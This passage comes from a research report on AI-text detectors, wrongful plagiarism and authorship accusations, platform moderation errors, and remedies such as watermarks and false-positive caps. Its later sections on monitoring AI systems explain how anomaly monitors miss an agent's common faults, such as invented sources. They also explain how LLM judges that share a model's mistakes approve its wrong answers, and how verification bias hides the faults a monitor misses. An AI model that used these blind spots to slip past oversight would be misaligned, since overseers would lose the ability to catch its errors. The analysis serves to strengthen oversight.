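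It can also help to have people write the abuse and a language model write only the polite version. Pletenev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which detoxification programs trained on such pairs performed about as well as those trained entirely on human text. Models seem better at writing ordinary polite prose than at reproducing the variety of human insults.

These successes involved real abuse, real prompts as guides, matched harmless examples or human checks. None of the studies trained a moderator on machine text and then compared its false-positive rates for dialect and standard English. It is plausible but unproven that synthetic training data makes moderators flag more harmless dialect.

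The choice of language model also matters when developers use one to label posts. Kath and colleagues describe research by Zhang in which models trained mainly to follow instructions labeled too few posts as abusive, while models with further training on human preferences, such as GPT-3.5, labeled too many. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's labels could therefore learn to flag too many posts, even if people had written every post in its training data.

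## What happens when automated flags lead to decisions?

Students who contested AI accusations before a court or ombudsman in 2025 and 2026 tended to win when the university had ignored their evidence or given poor reasons, and to lose when it had evidence beyond a detector's score. Most of these decisions did not settle who had written the text. Accused authors have even less chance of a clear answer, because an agent or publisher can drop a book without a hearing. Large platforms receive too many flags for people to check them all. When a program monitors an AI system, a wrong or missing flag may harm nobody who could complain.

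### Universities

One of the best-documented cases began in November 2024 with an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State. The judge, Marber (2026), recounts in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that a tutor in the university's support programme had helped him with it. The detector Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it a zero and reported Newby for misconduct. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance that a machine wrote it.

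The university's academic integrity officer upheld the charge and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to hold students responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal. The penalty was light, but the family hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

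In January 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the charge, that the officer had not considered the two contrary results, and that the university had denied Newby an adviser of his choice. She also held that his appeal was not a real one because the person who made the original decision heard it. Marber ruled only on the university's reasons and procedure, although CBS News reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI.

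A case in Minnesota ended the other way. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, describes how the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, over an exam that allowed course materials but not AI. Yang denied using AI and had a full hearing with witnesses and cross-examination. The panel relied on irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistent testimony and its trust in the graders' ability to recognise machine text, rather than on detector evidence. In February 2026, the state's Court of Appeals found that substantial evidence supported the panel's decision. Decisions made without detectors can still be wrong, because graders may also mistake an honest writer's style for a machine's.

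Invented references can be stronger evidence than a score, since anyone can check whether a source exists. A Dubai court pointed to such references when it upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, as Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*. By contrast, a student in Houston successfully appealed against an F, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*. In Russia, the Supreme Court of Tatarstan confirmed that a university had unlawfully expelled a linguistics student over her final thesis, according to RAPSI's *Суд признал незаконным отчисление студентки из-за подозрений в использовании ИИ* (2026). Life.ru's *Вуз в Татарстане отчислил дипломницу из-за решения ИИ и поплатился* (2026) explains that the suspicion came from checking software.

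The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) is the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. One of its case summaries, *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), concerns an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. In an oral exam about the work, the student mentioned using Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The misconduct panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The university's rules said the panel would ask for drafts, but it did not. It also did not consider whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to reconsider the case but accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help.

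The panel's misreading suggests that a flag can change how people interpret everything else an accused person tells them. If so, a human decision made after a flag is not an independent check on the detector.

In another case, a university relied on an oral exam without first showing the student its evidence. The student objected that it was hard to remember so long after handing in the work, and the OIA upheld the complaint. A postgraduate accused over false references supplied earlier versions of the essay and evidence of the real sources. The university didn't show how it had weighed them, and agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted using AI without declaring it.

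In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) notes that three of the four cases involved international or second-language students. Four cases are too few to show how often such students face accusations, but they show how a second language can complicate a defence. In two of the cases, the student had used a writing aid or looked up synonyms because they were writing in a second language.

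The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of wrongful accusations. In its *Casework note*, the OIA says AI complaints are still few and suggests that students who receive light penalties may be less likely to complain.

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that Bergin (2025) describes in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. We can't treat that quarter as the false-positive rate, because some of the dismissed students may have used AI, some of the rest may not have, and the rate also depends on how many honest students handed in work.

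Students can be harmed even when their cases are dismissed. The university took six months to clear a nursing student. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job. Another student supplied dozens of pages of evidence in response to a report that marked 84% of an essay as machine-generated. The university said it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's result was the only evidence, but emails and documents obtained by Bergin's colleagues indicate that it regularly relied on the report alone. The university stopped using the tool in March 2025.

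In schools, a flag may lead to a lower grade without any formal case. TechRound, a British news site, describes an American pupil whose grade fell after a detector flagged her work. She wrote to her teacher but got no reply. TechRound also cites a national poll in which more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used a detector in the previous school year. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) found that districts in several states were spending thousands of dollars on these tools despite research showing that the tools make mistakes.

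### Publishing

Freelance writers may never learn whether a flag was the reason they lost work. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw describes sending a sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw had written the sample herself. The client hired someone else but told NPR that the reasons were experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and sentence patterns and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human.

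Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that between 2021 and February 2023, monthly submissions doubled from about 1,100, and he had to stop accepting them for a time that February. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help if editors check the results. He thinks editors should reject a doubtful submission without accusing the writer. This protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who isn't told of the suspicion can't contest it.

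Three disputes over novels in 2026 depended on whether the author could prove how the book was written. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas, had won a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million. In July, his agents withdrew the manuscript because they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI use, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Falade said that the story and voice were his own and that he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed.

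The Haitian-Canadian writer Thelyson Orelien was accused of using AI to write a prize-winning novel. He denied it, and his publishers at first defended him, as Stargardter and Cheng (2026) report in *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*. A month later, his Canadian publisher cut ties with him after an outside analysis found traces of AI tools in the metadata of some files (information stored in a file about its history). Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that the publisher could not establish how AI had been used and thought there might never be a definite answer.

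In November, a British literary agent dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens over her first novel. According to an account that Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, the detector Pangram flagged the manuscript, but two others apparently did not. Mertens had given the agent eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. The agent still wrote to colleagues that a significant question remained. Mertens denies using AI, as The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports.

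None of the three has been proven to be a false accusation or a case of machine writing. The agents and publishers did not need proof, because doubt was enough to make the books hard to sell. SmarterArticles points to another commercial risk. A publisher might pay for a book that it cannot stop others from copying, because American copyright law does not protect material that a machine generated without sufficient human authorship.

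### Why is authorship hard to prove afterwards?

A finished text does not reliably show who wrote it, since a person and a language model can write the same paragraph. Other evidence comes from detectors, drafts, file histories and the writer's explanation, all of which have gaps.

Detectors may disagree, as they did over Newby's essay. A detector's clearance is stronger evidence of human authorship if the detector catches more machine text. Suppose three detectors each flag 95% of machine texts and 1% of human ones, and their errors are unrelated. A flag is then 95 times as likely for a machine text as for a human one, and a clearance is about 20 times (0.99/0.05) as likely for a human text as for a machine one. If one detector flags an essay and the other two clear it, the three results together favour human authorship by about 4 to 1.

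If the two detectors that cleared the essay catch only 20% of machine text, each clearance is only about 1.2 times as likely for a human text as for a machine text (0.99/0.80), and the three results together favour machine authorship by about 62 to 1. An accused student rarely knows the detectors' actual error rates, and the errors are often related because many detectors respond to the same features. Marber could fault the university for ignoring the contrary results without having to decide how much weight they deserved.

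Drafts and timestamps show that a file existed on a certain date, but the writer could have pasted in machine text, and a language model can produce a rough draft as easily as a polished one. A detailed editing history is better evidence, though many honest writers don't keep one. Metadata may show that someone opened a file in an AI tool, but not whether the tool corrected a comma or wrote the chapter.

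Comparing the text with a writer's earlier work can help, but a detector may misjudge published work. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that language models find text from their training data unusually predictable. In 2022, the science writer Janelle Shane tested a passage from her 2019 book, and a detector labeled it machine-written with 98.7% confidence. An investigator who ran an accused author's old books through such a detector could therefore get results that falsely suggest a long habit of using AI, even in books written before chatbots existed.

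Even knowing for certain whether AI wrote some of an essay might not settle a case. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out that a high detector score could reflect AI use that the student disclosed and the rules allowed. Several accused students had used Grammarly, which corrects grammar but can also generate text, and one believed the university permitted it. Such disputes are partly about what the rules meant when the student wrote the essay.

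Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the OIA's casework note, the university must show on the balance of probability that the student broke the rules, but the students Bergin interviewed felt they had to prove their innocence. Accused novelists have to persuade people who are free to stop dealing with them.

### A million posts a day

Platforms make far more decisions than universities do. If people write a million posts a day on a platform and its AI-text detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 10,000 posts a day, or 3.65 million a year.

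To find the wrongly flagged posts, reviewers would have to check the correct flags too. If the platform also receives a million machine posts a day and the detector catches 95% of them, it flags 960,000 posts in total, 10,000 of them wrongly. Checking them all at one a minute would take 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and about 99% of the posts they read would be machine-generated.

Reviewing only the flags that people appeal takes less work but leaves most mistakes uncorrected. Suppose that 5% of wrongly flagged people appeal, along with 1% of those whose machine posts were correctly flagged (both rates are assumptions). The platform then receives 500 justified and 9,500 unjustified appeals a day, which 21 reviewers could handle. Even if they judge every appeal correctly, each day's 9,500 wrongly flagged people who didn't appeal remain flagged. The platform would overturn only 0.05%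 of its flags, so using that figure as the error rate would underestimate it by a factor of 20.

Reviewers will probably also misjudge some appeals, since they have only a short post to go on, and the students who tested GLTR did little better than chance without it. Reviewers who know that 95% of appeals are unjustified may start to reject them by habit.

An anomaly detector that flags the rarest 5% of the stream could make the daily total much higher. In the extreme case described earlier, where 90% of the stream is machine text and every human text is rarer than every machine text, it would flag half of the million human posts.

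Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must give the user specific reasons and a way to complain. It must also disclose any use of automation. The requirement to give reasons does not cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so a person whose post a filter mistakes for spam might receive no explanation.

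Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which the platform may not make by automated means alone. Users can also go to a certified outside body, although its decisions are not binding. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules unless their platforms are very large.

The Act does not require a person to check the original flag, so the 9,500 wrongly flagged people in the example who did not complain could go through the whole process without anyone reading their posts. The Act does require platforms above the size limit to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But an average error rate would not reveal a high rate for second-language or dialect writers, who may also find it harder to write a complaint.

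The Act covers online services, so it would not help a student whose university has upheld a charge or an author whose agent has withdrawn a book. EU data protection law goes further in letting people, with some exceptions, demand human intervention when a fully automated decision has serious consequences for them. A university that convenes a panel after a flag has probably not made a fully automated decision, even if the panel gives the score too much weight.

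### Monitoring AI systems

Developers and companies also use automated flags to check what AI systems do. An anomaly detector might look for unusual behaviour in the records of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision), while an LLM judge might grade the agent's answers. If the detector learns what is normal from the agent's past output, it will treat the agent's common faults as normal.

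Suppose an agent invents a source in 5% of its reports, and a detector trained on earlier reports flags the most unusual 1%. Even if every flagged report had an invented source, the detector would miss at least four-fifths of the reports that did. In practice it would probably miss nearly all of them, because a fault that appears in one report out of twenty is not unusual. The detector would do better with a fault that appeared in one report out of a thousand, if it left some trace in the text. This is inferred from how anomaly detectors work, not from an experiment, but YouTube's engineers feared the same reversal when fake views became common.

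The same baseline can make human corrections look abnormal. Suppose an agent writes 98% of the messages in a shared log and people write the other 2%, mostly to point out mistakes. If every human message is rarer in style than every agent message, a detector that flags the rarest 1% of the log will flag half of the human messages and none of the agent's. A blunt "no, undo this" would get a higher anomaly score than a fluent account of a task the agent never finished.

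The effect on users could be similar. A program that looks for chatbot misuse might learn what is normal from other AI agents' requests, and then flag people who type in dialect or mix languages. This is again only an inference, partly supported by the retriever experiments described earlier. Training on machine-generated passages made those programs rank human text lower, but they were searching for relevant passages, not monitoring anyone.

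### Judges that make the same mistakes

An LLM judge can also fail because it can't answer the question correctly either, a problem researchers have tested directly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, measures how similar language models' mistakes are and whether judges favour models that resemble them.

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

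similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would choose the same answer about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 85% of the time, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

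Goel and colleagues had language models judge whether other models had answered questions correctly. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2, assessed about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

In a simplified example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A judge answers the same questions, also gets 900 right, and approves only the answers that match its own.

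| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the judge approves | At most 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 90 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Score the judge gives the model | 81% to 82% | 90% |

The judge that shares the model's mistakes gives the model a score of 90%, which is correct, even though the judge approved half of the wrong answers and rejected 50 correct ones. A developer who checked only the total would conclude that this judge was the better of the two, although it is much worse at finding errors.

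Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If this continues, a judge from a different company may be a less independent check than it appears. Models also seem to share preferences in style. In Żatuchin's analysis of product descriptions, discussed earlier, all five models preferred machine prose, whichever model had written it.

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on examples labeled by a weaker one. The stronger model improved more when the two models' knowledge differed, because the weaker model's labels could then provide information it lacked.

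All 38 models date from 2024 and the questions had definite answers, so the results may not carry over to current models, or to a judge deciding whether an agent behaved honestly. The experiments also did not test whether training on machine text causes models to share mistakes. It plausibly does, since a model trained on another model's output learns to imitate its errors too.

### What human reviewers never see

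Companies often have people check what an automated monitor has flagged. This can correct false positives, but it gives the reviewers almost no information about what the monitor missed. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are faulty. A monitor flags 90% of the 600 whose faults are obvious and 5% of the 400 that look like the system's ordinary work. It also flags 640 outputs that have nothing wrong with them.

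| | Actual number | Number that reviewers see |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous faults | 600 | 540 |
| Ordinary-looking faults | 400 | 20 |
| Outputs with no fault | 99,000 | 640 |

Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, ordinary-looking faults make up less than 4% of the faults they find, although they make up 40% of all faults. The reviewers can report that 47% of flags were correct, but they cannot calculate that the monitor missed 440 faults. Checking a sample of unflagged outputs might not alert them either, because 1,000 chosen at random would contain only about four faults.

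The distortion grows if the company retrains the monitor on the reviewers' verdicts and treats everything unflagged as normal. In the example, 380 ordinary-looking faults would enter the training data as examples of good work. If a user complained about one of them and the monitor set the complaint aside as an anomaly, the company would lose evidence that could have corrected the label. The retrained monitor would probably flag even fewer of these faults, so the reviewers would record fewer of them even if they were as common as before.

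## What reduces wrongful flags?

If an operator defines normal text by a fixed collection of human writing, people's texts don't look rarer as the share of machine text grows. Capping the false-positive rate for each group of writers limits how often people are flagged because their writing resembles what the detector looks for. Operators can use evidence of where a text came from instead of judging its style, but people without such evidence may come under suspicion. Every remedy either lets through more machine text or abuse, or makes more work for honest people.

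### A fixed collection of human writing

The simplest way to keep machine text out of a reference set is to use writing from before ChatGPT's release. A detector that uses such a set can still treat minorities within it unfairly. Suppose 1% of the set's texts are in one dialect, and the detector scores them all as rarer than the rest. If the operator flags any text that would be among the rarest 1% of the set, the detector flags everyone who writes in that dialect, even with no machine text in the set. To avoid this, the operator can divide the set by dialect, language level and genre, and flag a text only if it would be among the rarest 1% in every group. The detector then flags at most about 1% of the dialect texts, and writers don't have to tell the operator their dialect. However, spam gets through if it looks ordinary in even one group.

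People have to check a set of pre-chatbot texts by hand, because old collections contain garbled text, and programs that search for dialect also pick up junk and imitations. An early date is good evidence that no chatbot wrote a text, but the text may still be a poor example of how people write.

The set also becomes outdated. A collection that ends in 2021 contains no slang from 2026 and none of the habits people have picked up from chatbots. Older changes in style may matter less for AI-text detectors. Smirnov found that a detector could separate machine text from tweets written in 2009 as well as from informal writing from 2023. But by 2023 chatbots had hardly had time to influence how people wrote, so this result doesn't show that a set from before 2022 will work for today's writers.

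Adding recent human writing requires some proof that people wrote it. An AI-text detector is a poor way to choose the texts, because it would remove plain writing by second-language speakers. Supervised exams are a better source, but a program can learn little from timed essays about how people write on a forum.

### A cap on false positives

The operator first caps the share of human texts the detector may wrongly flag, then accepts whatever detection rate results. This mainly addresses human texts that are flagged because they resemble machine-generated text.

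To set the threshold, the operator runs the detector on human texts like those it will judge and ranks their scores. With 1,999 texts, a threshold at the tenth-highest score gives an expected false-positive rate of 0.5%. A new human text from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 2,000th when added to the list, and its score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten.

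This is an average over many possible samples, and any one sample may be unlucky. The operator therefore has to check the threshold on other human texts. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent texts is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a detector flags none of 598 human-written texts, the operator can put a 95% upper bound of 0.5% on its false-positive rate. With one wrongful flag, the same bound requires about 950 texts, and with two, about 1,260.

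A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of texts still has a 45% chance of flagging at least one in a test of 600, so a test that small will often reject a good detector. Smaller tests, such as those on the 91 TOEFL essays, establish very little.

Each group needs its own test, because the average rate of wrongful flags can be low even when the rate in a small group is high. Testing ten groups would require about 6,000 texts. Testing every combination of four dialects, three language levels and five genres would require about 36,000, preferably all by different people. Few schools could collect that many, but a company that sells detectors could, and it could publish the results for each group.

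If an operator caps the rate of wrongful flags using one kind of writing, the cap may not protect people who write differently. Smirnov set eight detectors to flag 5% of informal human texts. At those settings, the four strongest flagged 71% to 98% of formal essays by native speakers, while the other four flagged 2% to 12%.

Meeting the cap for every group reduces detection somewhat. Suppose machine text scores 4 standard deviations above the average for one group of writers and 3.5 above the average for another, and all the scores follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that flags 1% of the first group catches 95% of machine text, but it also flags 3.4% of the second group. Raising the threshold until it flags only 1% of the second group reduces detection to 88%. Separate thresholds would avoid some of this loss, but the operator would need to know each writer's group, and a cheat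 could claim to belong to the group with the more lenient threshold.

Retraining a detector to protect one group can move its errors to another. If the detector must still catch the same share of machine text, flagging less of one kind of human writing may mean flagging more of another. When Smirnov added second-language essays as well as formal ones to the human training examples, the detector flagged 17% of second-language essays, but the rate for formal essays rose from 42% to 50%.

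Operators may be able to predict which groups most need testing. Smirnov measured how close seven groups' writing was to machine text in a language model's internal representation. Ranking the groups by this closeness gave almost the same order as ranking them by false-positive rate (rank correlation 0.986), even for detectors that were not used to develop the measure.

### Comparing two probabilities

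A moderation filter can divide a text's probability among known abusive posts by its probability among ordinary ones. A harmless comment in an uncommon dialect may be improbable in both collections, so the ratio stays near 1 and the filter doesn't flag it. This reduces false positives caused by rarity. But a new kind of fraud, unlike anything in either collection, may also have a ratio near 1, so the filter may miss it, and catching new frauds is a main reason to use an anomaly detector. The ratio is also unreliable for very rare texts, because the filter has few similar examples to estimate either probability from.

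AI-text detectors can use a similar comparison as a baseline, which simple predictability scores lack. Smirnov trained a small language model on a broad collection of human writing, then used it to adjust a predictability score. The AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 for separating machine text from New York Times articles, and from 0.805 to 0.907 for separating it from formal essays. These results use the best weighting of the two scores, which an operator would not know in advance. Such scores may also catch less text from new language models.

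### When a detector should not answer

A detector can return no verdict on texts that contain too little evidence. Hao calls it effectively meaningless to ask whether a single word or short phrase is machine-generated, since either a person or a language model could easily have produced it.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reviews theoretical work on how much text a detector needs. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/γ², where γ is the total variation distance between human and machine text. If new language models halve that distance, a detector needs about four times as many samples for the same accuracy.

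Suppose each word provides a little independent evidence, so the gap between human and machine scores, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the text's length. If the gap is 4 at 1,600 words, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches 95% of machine texts. At 400 words, the gap is 2 and the detector catches 37%. At 100 words, the gap is 1 and it catches 9%. Good commercial detectors need far fewer words than in this example.

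A detector that abstained on short texts would rarely give a verdict on a platform where most posts are short. It could instead combine several posts from one account, as in Ghosal and colleagues' example of deciding whether a Twitter account belongs to a person or a bot. Combining posts provides more evidence, but a mistake then affects everything the person has posted. This approach also fails if someone writes some posts alone and others with a chatbot.

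Mixed authorship is a reason for a detector to abstain, even on long texts. According to Hao, no generally applicable method reliably identifies text that combines human and machine writing. A detector that has to choose between "human" and "machine" will therefore give a misleading answer about a student's essay that a chatbot has corrected. "Cannot tell" is a better answer, as long as the school does not treat it as a mild accusation.

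### Evidence of where a text came from

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds to its text as it generates it. In one design, a secret key randomly divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. A person who does not know the key will choose from that half about 50% of the time. If g of a text's n words come from the favoured half, the score

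z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

measures how far the count is above chance. For example, if 130 of 200 words come from the favoured half, z is about 4.2. Human text would reach a count that high by chance about once in 75,000 texts.

Because the randomness comes from the key, the operator can set the false-positive rate without a model of human writing, and the rate is the same for formal essays, dialect and second-language writing. The calculation assumes that each word is an independent draw, so the program should count a repeated phrase only once.

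Watermarks mainly reduce false positives that occur when human writing resembles machine text. They could also reduce those that occur because human writing is rare, since an operator could remove watermarked text from an anomaly detector's reference set without also removing plain human writing.

However, a watermark requires the language model's developer to cooperate, and Hao notes that even modest paraphrasing or editing can weaken or erase it. Ghosal and colleagues report a mathematical limit on detection after paraphrasing:

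share of paraphrased texts caught ≤ false-positive rate + D

If the total variation distance between paraphrased machine text and human text is 0.3, a test with a 1% false-positive rate catches at most 31% of paraphrased texts. This distance is usually larger for longer texts, so the limit matters most for short ones.

Text without a watermark may still be machine-generated, because anyone can use a language model that doesn't add one. A watermark test therefore cannot clear a student whom another detector has accused. Finding a watermark doesn't prove cheating either, because the rules may allow some use of AI.

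Signed provenance provides evidence of how a document was written that doesn't depend on its wording. A writing program can attach a record of when and how someone produced the document, with a cryptographic signature that stops matching if anyone alters either one. But the record is lost when someone copies the words into a web form. Even an intact signature verifies only what the program recorded, and the writer could have been copying a chatbot's answer from another screen.

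A detailed record of the writing process makes such copying easier to notice. Hao explains that people composing an essay pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise, while pasted or copied text largely lacks these patterns. This evidence is most useful in supervised computer exams, where the testing organisation can record every keystroke.

Keystroke records also raise privacy problems, because typing patterns can identify a person. Hao cites research that used these patterns to recognise people who had taken a test before. Some honest writers can't provide a normal record, including those who dictate, draft on paper or share a computer. As more people keep records, not having one becomes more unusual. An institution that treated a missing record as suspicious would repeat the mistake of flagging honest writers because they are unusual.

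If essay questions are fixed, an institution can also look for overlap with known machine text. Hao and a colleague built GPTCollider to do this. A testing organisation has language models write perhaps 200 essays on each question, and the program compares students' answers with them. An accused student can see the matching passages, which is fairer than an unexplained score. But students answering the same question may also use the same stock phrases, and the method is impractical when questions are open-ended or change often.

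### Limits that ignore style

Some institutions have responded by limiting how much each person can submit. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two new papers a month and have at most three active submissions at a time (Gault, 2026). Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

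The limit does not depend on writing style, whether plain or unusual, and it may help people who submit rarely. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a small proportion of authors were taking up so much of the volunteer moderators' time that other people's papers could be delayed for days or weeks.

The limit burdens people who submit many papers, including good ones. In a critical blog post, Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards the limit, and argues that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Avasthi had Claude draft the post from a list of complaints, then argued with it and revised the text, so a detector could not sensibly label the post human or machine. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, and expects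 large collaborations to take turns submitting, which people who work alone cannot do.

In October, the limit's first month, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have had an effect, since the number might have risen further without it.

An earlier arXiv rule puts more of the burden on newcomers. Gault explains that until January 2026 a new author needed only an academic email address, but now needs an endorsement from an established author. This could exclude capable researchers who have no contacts in the field, regardless of how they write.

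### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will test whether authors understand their papers. Every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video of an author explaining the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, this is because AI has made it much easier to produce a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem. Authors may use language models if they disclose any substantial use. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, they don't have to disclose minor corrections to grammar or clarity, so second-language authors can get this help without drawing attention to it.

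STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a talk of about 20 to 30 minutes, given by at least one author who is visible on screen. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. If they do not upload a video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

The video could move the disadvantage from writing to speaking. It may be harder to make for someone who stammers, is very anxious on camera or speaks English less well than they write it. STOC ignores production quality, but its instructions let reviewers reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk. Authors can email the committee's chair to request an exception, but some would have to reveal a disability to justify it. A team can choose its best speaker, so the requirement is hardest on people who work alone.

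STOC also tells reviewers who wrote each paper and limits each person to five submissions. The limit applies to every listed author, so a student may be unable to submit a joint paper if a senior co-author is already on five others.

The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, more than the roughly 800 submitted in each of the previous two years and the 1,200 to 1,600 or so that the committee expected. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take almost 700 hours, or 7 hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos and may concentrate on papers they already suspect. If a paper's style makes them suspicious, writers with that style will still face more scrutiny. STOC describes the policies as experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

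### Human readers

People who often use language models for writing can be very good at recognising machine text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five such people judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them human-written. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article. People with little of this experience did much worse.

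This result supports review by several experienced readers, but not by whichever teacher or moderator is available. Even if the readers had wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, that would only rule out false-positive rates above about 2%. The readers also used formality and words that language models overuse as clues, so they may share the bias that some detectors have against formal writers.

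Review helps most when readers do not rely on the detector's score. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and a reader would misjudge 10% of those. Together they wrongly accuse 0.1% of human writers. If the reader accepts half of the flags without checking and judges the rest independently, the rate rises to 0.55%. The Newby case at Adelphi University suggests that reviewers do sometimes defer to detectors, but it does not show how common this is.

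An institution can make readers less likely to defer to the detector by hiding its scores and mixing flagged texts with unflagged ones, so that readers have to judge each text for themselves. Using equal numbers of each doubles the reading. A university with a few dozen cases a year could probably manage that, but a platform with hundreds of thousands of flags a day could do it only for a sample.
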